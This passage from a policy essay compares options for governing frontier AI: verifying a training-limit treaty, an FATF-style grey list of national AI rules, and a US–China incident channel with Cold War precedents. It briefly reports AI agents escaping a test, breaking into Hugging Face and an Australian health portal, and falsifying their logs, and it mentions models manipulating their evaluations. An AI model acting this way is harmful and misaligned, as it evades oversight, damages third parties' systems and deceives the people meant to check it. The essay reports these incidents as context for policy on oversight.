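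Daley suggests designing equipment that reveals only whether a country is complying, and letting that country check what inspectors collected. Both sides would also agree in advance which forms of cheating to test for, so that nobody can raise a new one each time a deal is near. Even so, some information would leak. Daley's example of an agreement is more modest than MIRI's. The United States and China would announce training runs above a certain size and let a joint secretariat monitor them. This would give each country warning of what the other was building, but would not limit the size of the runs.

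### Would it take too long?

Inspection systems have usually taken decades to mature. START I was negotiated on and off for nine years. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. The rules for inspecting chemical plants have needed little change since 1997. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change every 6 to 24 months, so AI inspectors would have to keep rewriting their rules.

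Scher and colleagues reply that governments can do the early work now and should have a text ready when they decide to act. The Antarctic Treaty took only 19 months to negotiate. Chinese and Western researchers have already done some of the preparation together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) sets out three complementary approaches to verification.

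Governments can also prepare for a treaty by monitoring their own AI industries. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses game theory to model two states that would both prefer restraint but cannot see whether the other is cheating. A state that has no clear view of its own AI industry cannot prove that it is complying, so the study recommends chip registries, licences and audits before any treaty exists. Delay is dangerous in the model because the threat of punishment does little to deter cheating once the states think that artificial general intelligence is close, since a cheater would expect to win before sanctions took effect.

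These replies answer the objection for registries and joint tests, which can start without a treaty, but less well for the full MIRI agreement. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that chips able to report reliably on their own use would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to work inside the buildings.

### Can governments ban research?

The proposed ban depends on distinguishing general AI research from work on a single application, which can be very hard when the research is being done. Scher and colleagues give the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of a sudden advance, and cite an estimate that it cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2. Google researchers introduced it in a 2017 paper about machine translation, so an official applying the draft's rules might well have allowed it as work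 on a single application.

Policing the ban would be difficult too. A large secret project needs chips and hundreds of people, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could explore new kinds of AI unnoticed. They rely partly on most scientists' desire to obey the law, keep their jobs and publish. In 1975, for example, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA. Governments have had less success when researchers disagreed with them, as when the United States tried to suppress the RSA encryption algorithm.

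The ban could still be worthwhile even if it only slowed research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, one H100 could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and the limit on unregistered clusters would no longer serve its purpose. If the ban halved the speed of progress, governments would have about five years before that happened.

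### Force as a penalty

The draft's precedents for Protective Actions include the strikes on Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025. Those strikes weaken the case for such actions, because they ended the IAEA's access and left it unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium. The draft also requires only "credible evidence", which the United States believed it had about Iraq in 2003. An attack on data centres in China or the United States would be much more dangerous, because both have nuclear weapons. A promise not to retaliate would be hard to keep after an air strike, and countries outside the agreement would not have made that promise.

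The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but a training run is not an armed attack, however dangerous the resulting model might be.

Scher and colleagues answer that states already use force against weapons programmes, and that written conditions should make such attacks rarer and more limited. They also argue that a government which thinks superintelligence would benefit it will stop only if it fears being stopped. That may be true, but other penalties could produce the same fear. In their notes, they mention switches with which the United States and China could disable each other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Both need hardware that does not exist yet, and a false alarm could still cause large losses. But neither requires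 bombing, and work on such devices should come before any clause that authorises air strikes.

### Giving up a technology without a substitute

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* raises a historical objection, finding no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute for it. MIRI's precedents fit that pattern, because the countries that scrapped battleships in the 1920s kept other battleships, and those that limited the size of nuclear tests kept their bombs.

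Scher and colleagues would reply that superintelligence is no use as a weapon if nobody can control it, so a state gives up nothing by not building it. But governments would have to believe this, and the limit of 10^24 FLOP would also forbid many useful models that are under control. The draft reduces this loss by letting members keep their existing models, but these would fall behind those of any country that cheated.

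### A limit that goes out of date

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would test newly trained models and lower the limit if necessary as algorithms improve. But after the 30-day emergency period, a lower limit would need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either country could let the limit rise again by doing nothing.

Limits on training also do not cover what people do with existing models. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that such models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence themselves, and warned that monitoring would become harder if this changed. Companies have since released far more capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A treaty written now would probably have to cover how companies use their models as well as how they train them. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* on the law and policy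 site Just Security, argue that states can constrain both development and deployment in ways that can be verified and independently audited.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a different solution, which two of them explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making chips that are practical only for inference. Governments could also require the new chips to run only approved models. As the new chips replaced the old ones, a developer with better algorithms would have less and less hardware to run them on. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of the same group, estimates that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. A small training run on a single computer might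 still be undetectable.

The plan would still require inspectors. The world already has about 20 million H100-equivalents, and most of those chips can train models as well as run them. Inspectors would have to track where the chips were and what they were computing until their owners retired them.

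## Agreements without inspectors: standards bodies and the US–China incident channel

A treaty with inspectors would require the United States and China to open their data centres to each other, and neither government has agreed to that. An international body could instead judge how well each government regulates its own AI companies, without visiting the companies. Governments could also promise to warn each other about AI incidents.

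Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December for a standards body. He sees little hope at the moment of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, but thinks governments could set up a standards body within months. The idea goes back to Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), who proposed certifying countries rather than companies, on the model of the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering.

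### How the grey and black lists work

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for stopping money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It began as one of several measures against the drug trade in the declaration that G7 leaders issued at their Paris summit in July 1989. The declaration, available online from the American Presidency Project, calls for a task force of summit participants and other interested countries, with a report due by April 1990. The FATF was set up without ratification by any parliament and has since grown from 16 members to 40. About 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

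The FATF needed no treaty because its standards do not bind anyone directly. Each government writes them into its own law and enforces them on its own banks. The FATF and its regional partners then assess whether the law meets the standards and whether it works in practice. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* sets out what triggers a closer review, such as a country falling short on 20 or more of the 40 standards, or assessors finding its measures largely ineffective for at least six of 11 intended outcomes. The country then has a year to improve before the FATF may name it in public.

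The FATF updates two lists three times a year. Countries on the grey list have serious weaknesses but have committed to fixing them by agreed dates. The FATF asks all governments to require extra checks on transactions with countries on the black list and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures against them. A country can leave the grey list once it has completed nearly all of its action plan and FATF assessors have visited to confirm the government's reforms, which does not involve searching banks for dirty money.

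Most of the pressure comes from banks. According to The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), grey-listing does not by itself require a bank to scrutinise every customer connected with the country. But a bank that mishandles a risky customer can be fined billions and lose the partners it needs to make dollar payments. Trager explains that many banks therefore stop all business with black-listed countries, and that grey-listed countries face higher costs and less investment.

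According to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from Madagascar's financial intelligence agency, SAMIFIN, the FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories by October 2024 and named 112 of them, and 85 of those had made the necessary reforms and come off the lists. That success rate of about three-quarters is impressive for a body that cannot fine anyone, although it measures reforms and not how much money criminals still launder. In late 2026 the black list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Iran and North Korea, which also defied the IAEA, had already lost most of their access to the world's banks, so the FATF had little left to threaten them with.

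### A grey list for AI

Trager's organisation would also start with a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers. Its members would agree on standards for national AI laws. These might ban the release of models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety evaluations, and allow AI to develop its successors only under strict supervision and only if someone can stop it. Checking whether a country had adopted the standards would be easy because laws are public. For example, officials could read US statutes and executive orders to find out whether companies must report AI incidents.

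Countries that fell short of the standards would lose trade. Members could refuse AI products from companies whose supply chains run through a badly regulated country, and refuse to sell that country chips, cloud computing or the most capable models. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines and South Korea memory chips. Countries that met the standards would get easier access to models and computing power, according to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, the Bulgarian news site Actualno's summary of the article. Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a country might have to impose the trade restrictions itself before it could be certified. Each new member would then make staying out more expensive for the rest.

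Cutting off a country's access to models is harder than refusing to ship it a machine. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users for 18 days, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports.

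Cloud companies would do the job that banks do for the FATF. They would analyse how customers use their chips and report violations to their governments. If every member imposed the same duty, no company would need to fear losing customers to a competitor that monitored them less. Trager hopes this system could grow into a worldwide registry of compute.

An organisation founded in months could still take years to become effective. The FATF did not name any countries until 2000, more than a decade after its creation, according to White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*. An AI body could use similar lists from its first day, and the FATF can act quickly. It adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the FATF's one-year grace period would be far too long for AI, since a site like New Carlisle could repeat the Grok 4 training run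 in three weeks.

### What such a body would miss

Trager accepts that the organisation could not match nuclear verification, and that it could not stop a secret government programme unless members also tracked chips and allowed on-site inspections.

An AI organisation modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) might also miss a good deal in private companies. A bank reports on its customers, and it usually has more to lose by protecting a launderer than by turning one in. Several of the largest AI developers, including Google, own the data centres they train in, so they would be reporting on themselves. A government could also pass an excellent law and barely enforce it. The FATF dealt with this by grading results as well as laws. But an assessor checking whether a regulator had properly examined a frontier model would need to see much of what the regulator saw, and so would need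 some of the access the organisation was meant to do without.

The United States and China matter most and would also be the hardest countries to list. To bring them in, Trager would give both permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus. They would have to follow the same rules as everyone else, but each could presumably block its own listing. The FATF has also been cautious with large countries. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but has not put it on the black list.

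The United States already lets the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) judge its laws. FATF members adopted an evaluation of the United States in October 2026, and it is due to be published in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. If Washington accepts outside review for its banks, it has no obvious reason in principle to reject it for its AI companies.

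Trager thinks the organisation would be worth having even if both countries stayed out at first, because American and Chinese companies would have to respect its standards to keep selling in Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that access to the combined markets of middle powers should be conditional on independent audits and tests before release.

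But a rule about sales applies only after a model has been trained and tested. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, and one entered an Australian government health portal. Biometric Update points out that these incidents happened during testing, before the systems reached any customers. Refusing to import a dangerous model does not stop its developer from training it or losing control of it. A grey list would probably do most good by preventing companies from moving to countries with lax rules, but it would do much less about the companies already in the United States and China.

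Shlomit Wagman, who used to chair the FATF's risk group, argued in Fortune in May 2026 that finance is a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons are. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or models trying to manipulate their evaluations. When the signs appeared, both countries would slow or pause particular kinds of development. This would be more useful than a permanent speed limit, but the signs would appear inside companies, so each government would need a way to learn what the other's companies had seen.

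### From Beijing to the Security Council

OpenAI proposed a global AI organisation in May 2026, just as President Trump arrived in Beijing for talks with President Xi. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said the United States could lead the organisation with China as a member, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. Lehane compared it to the IAEA and suggested building it by linking the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with similar institutes abroad. The IAEA carries out inspections and also publishes safety standards for nuclear power, which are mostly advisory. A network of institutes would resemble the standards side of the IAEA, since linking them would not give anyone the right to enter a data centre.

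On 21 September OpenAI again asked the United States to lead a coalition on common standards. Washington was also exploring a hotline with China, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026). The next day Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

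The Security Council met on AI on 23 September, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the briefings. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common ways to measure what models can do, and for fast, accurate reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted better means of verification. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of an AI incident.

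Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, replied that discussions at the UN "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He urged each country to make its own rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he said governments could still share good practice. His position leaves slightly more room for international agreement than it seems to, because Trager's organisation would also rely on national rules. However, it would pass judgement on those rules, which Kratsios would presumably call global governance.

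China took the opposite line on institutions. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Most of his criticism was about access to technology. In a statement quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their lead through monopoly, and said AI should not become a game for rich countries. China had made similar points in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which supports discussing an AI institution within the UN and opposes exclusive groups. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. None of these proposals would let foreigners check what models are being trained in Chinese data centres.

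Many other governments wanted more than either power was offering. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* lists calls for a UN convention (Türkiye), a framework convention (Singapore), and mandatory testing and incident reporting (Germany and Singapore). In a declaration led by Finland and Norway, more than 30 countries asked whether AI needs a new institution. Britain promised to work towards a single set of global principles and standards, and to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.

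### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. That week the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They spoke of "minimum guardrails" for AI but did not define them, and they discussed keeping humans involved in military decisions. The two countries had already agreed in November 2024 not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI (The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal*, 2026). Trump also repeated his opposition to "globalist regulation". Any guardrails would therefore have to come from a deal between the two governments or from each country's own law.

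The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December to build support for a larger UN dialogue in May 2027. Neither meeting can bind the United States or China.

### What the incident channel lacks

The two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. An AI agent that breaks into a power company in the other country would surely qualify. It is less clear whether one government should report that a company lost control of a model for an hour before containing it, or that someone stole a model's weights. It is also unclear whether incidents in third countries count. The Australian health portal had no connection to China, but the same agent could have done more harm elsewhere.

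The two governments have also not announced who will staff the channel. An official who receives a warning at night needs technical experts to interpret it and someone with the authority to act. China has sometimes left such calls unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. The officials who run an AI channel would need standing instructions to answer even when relations are bad.

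The most serious gap is that neither side can check what the other tells it. Suppose software running in China attacks an American hospital network, and Beijing sends a message that an AI agent has escaped from a company's test. This could be true, or Chinese hackers could be using the story as cover, and the attack would look the same to the Americans either way. To tell the difference, they would need the agent's logs. The company that holds the logs might have good reasons not to share them, or the agent might have falsified them, as Trager says OpenAI's agents did.

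Governments can pass on only what they know, and most incidents begin inside private companies. The standards body and the channel would therefore work better together. If a common standard required companies in both countries to report incidents to their own government within a day or two, the governments would at least have information to share through the channel.

### Did the 1963 hotline lead to inspections?

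The obvious precedent is the direct line between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 some messages had taken hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a teleprinter link. They went on to reach several other agreements:

| Year | Agreement | How each side could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline | It could not |
| 1963 | Ban on nuclear tests except underground | With its own instruments |
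| 1971 | Promise to report nuclear accidents | It could not, apart from its own warning systems |
| 1972 | Rules for warships and aircraft that meet at sea | By observing the encounters |
| 1972 | Limits on missile defences and missile launchers | By satellite |
| 1987 | Ban on intermediate-range missiles | By inspecting each other's sites |

Inspections of missile sites did follow, but 24 years after the hotline. The hotline probably deserves little credit for them, since Soviet policy on inspection changed only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. The arms race continued in the meantime, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and the mid-1980s.

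The hotline was still worth having, because it made an accidental war less likely. The agreements of 1971 and 1972 are better models for AI, because they specified what the two sides had to do. The 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident in which a nuclear weapon might explode, if the incident could start a war. Under the 1972 agreement on encounters at sea, the navies met every year to review what had gone wrong. A US–China agreement could adopt both practices without inspectors.

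### A first step, or a substitute

Those who see the channel as a first step can point out that international bodies often start out weak. The FATF had no lists for its first decade, and the IAEA's powers grew in stages. The Korea Times article sketches a path from voluntary pledges between laboratories to binding rules and an international enforcement body. Officials who had handled several small incidents together would know whom to call in a large one and would have agreed on some definitions. The channel costs very little, so even a modest chance that it leads to something stronger would justify it.

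The less hopeful reading is that the channel makes it easier to keep racing. Both presidents can now say they have done something about AI safety, and neither has had to slow a company down. Better communication makes the race a little safer, which weakens the argument for stopping it. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for international rules while continuing to build more capable models, and they would accept common standards much more readily than a limit on training. Trump's statements support this reading, since he wants guardrails with China and has promised to encourage AI, not restrain it.

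The Cold War record fits the "substitute" reading better for the first two decades and the "first step" reading after that. AI developers may move too fast to give governments two decades. The channel looks more like a substitute as long as it consists of a telephone number and an undefined promise. It would start to look like a first step if, during 2027, the two governments agreed on what counts as an incident, rehearsed a response together and began to tell each other about their largest training runs in advance. Each side could compare the other's announcements with its own intelligence, and governments could later send inspectors to check the announced runs.
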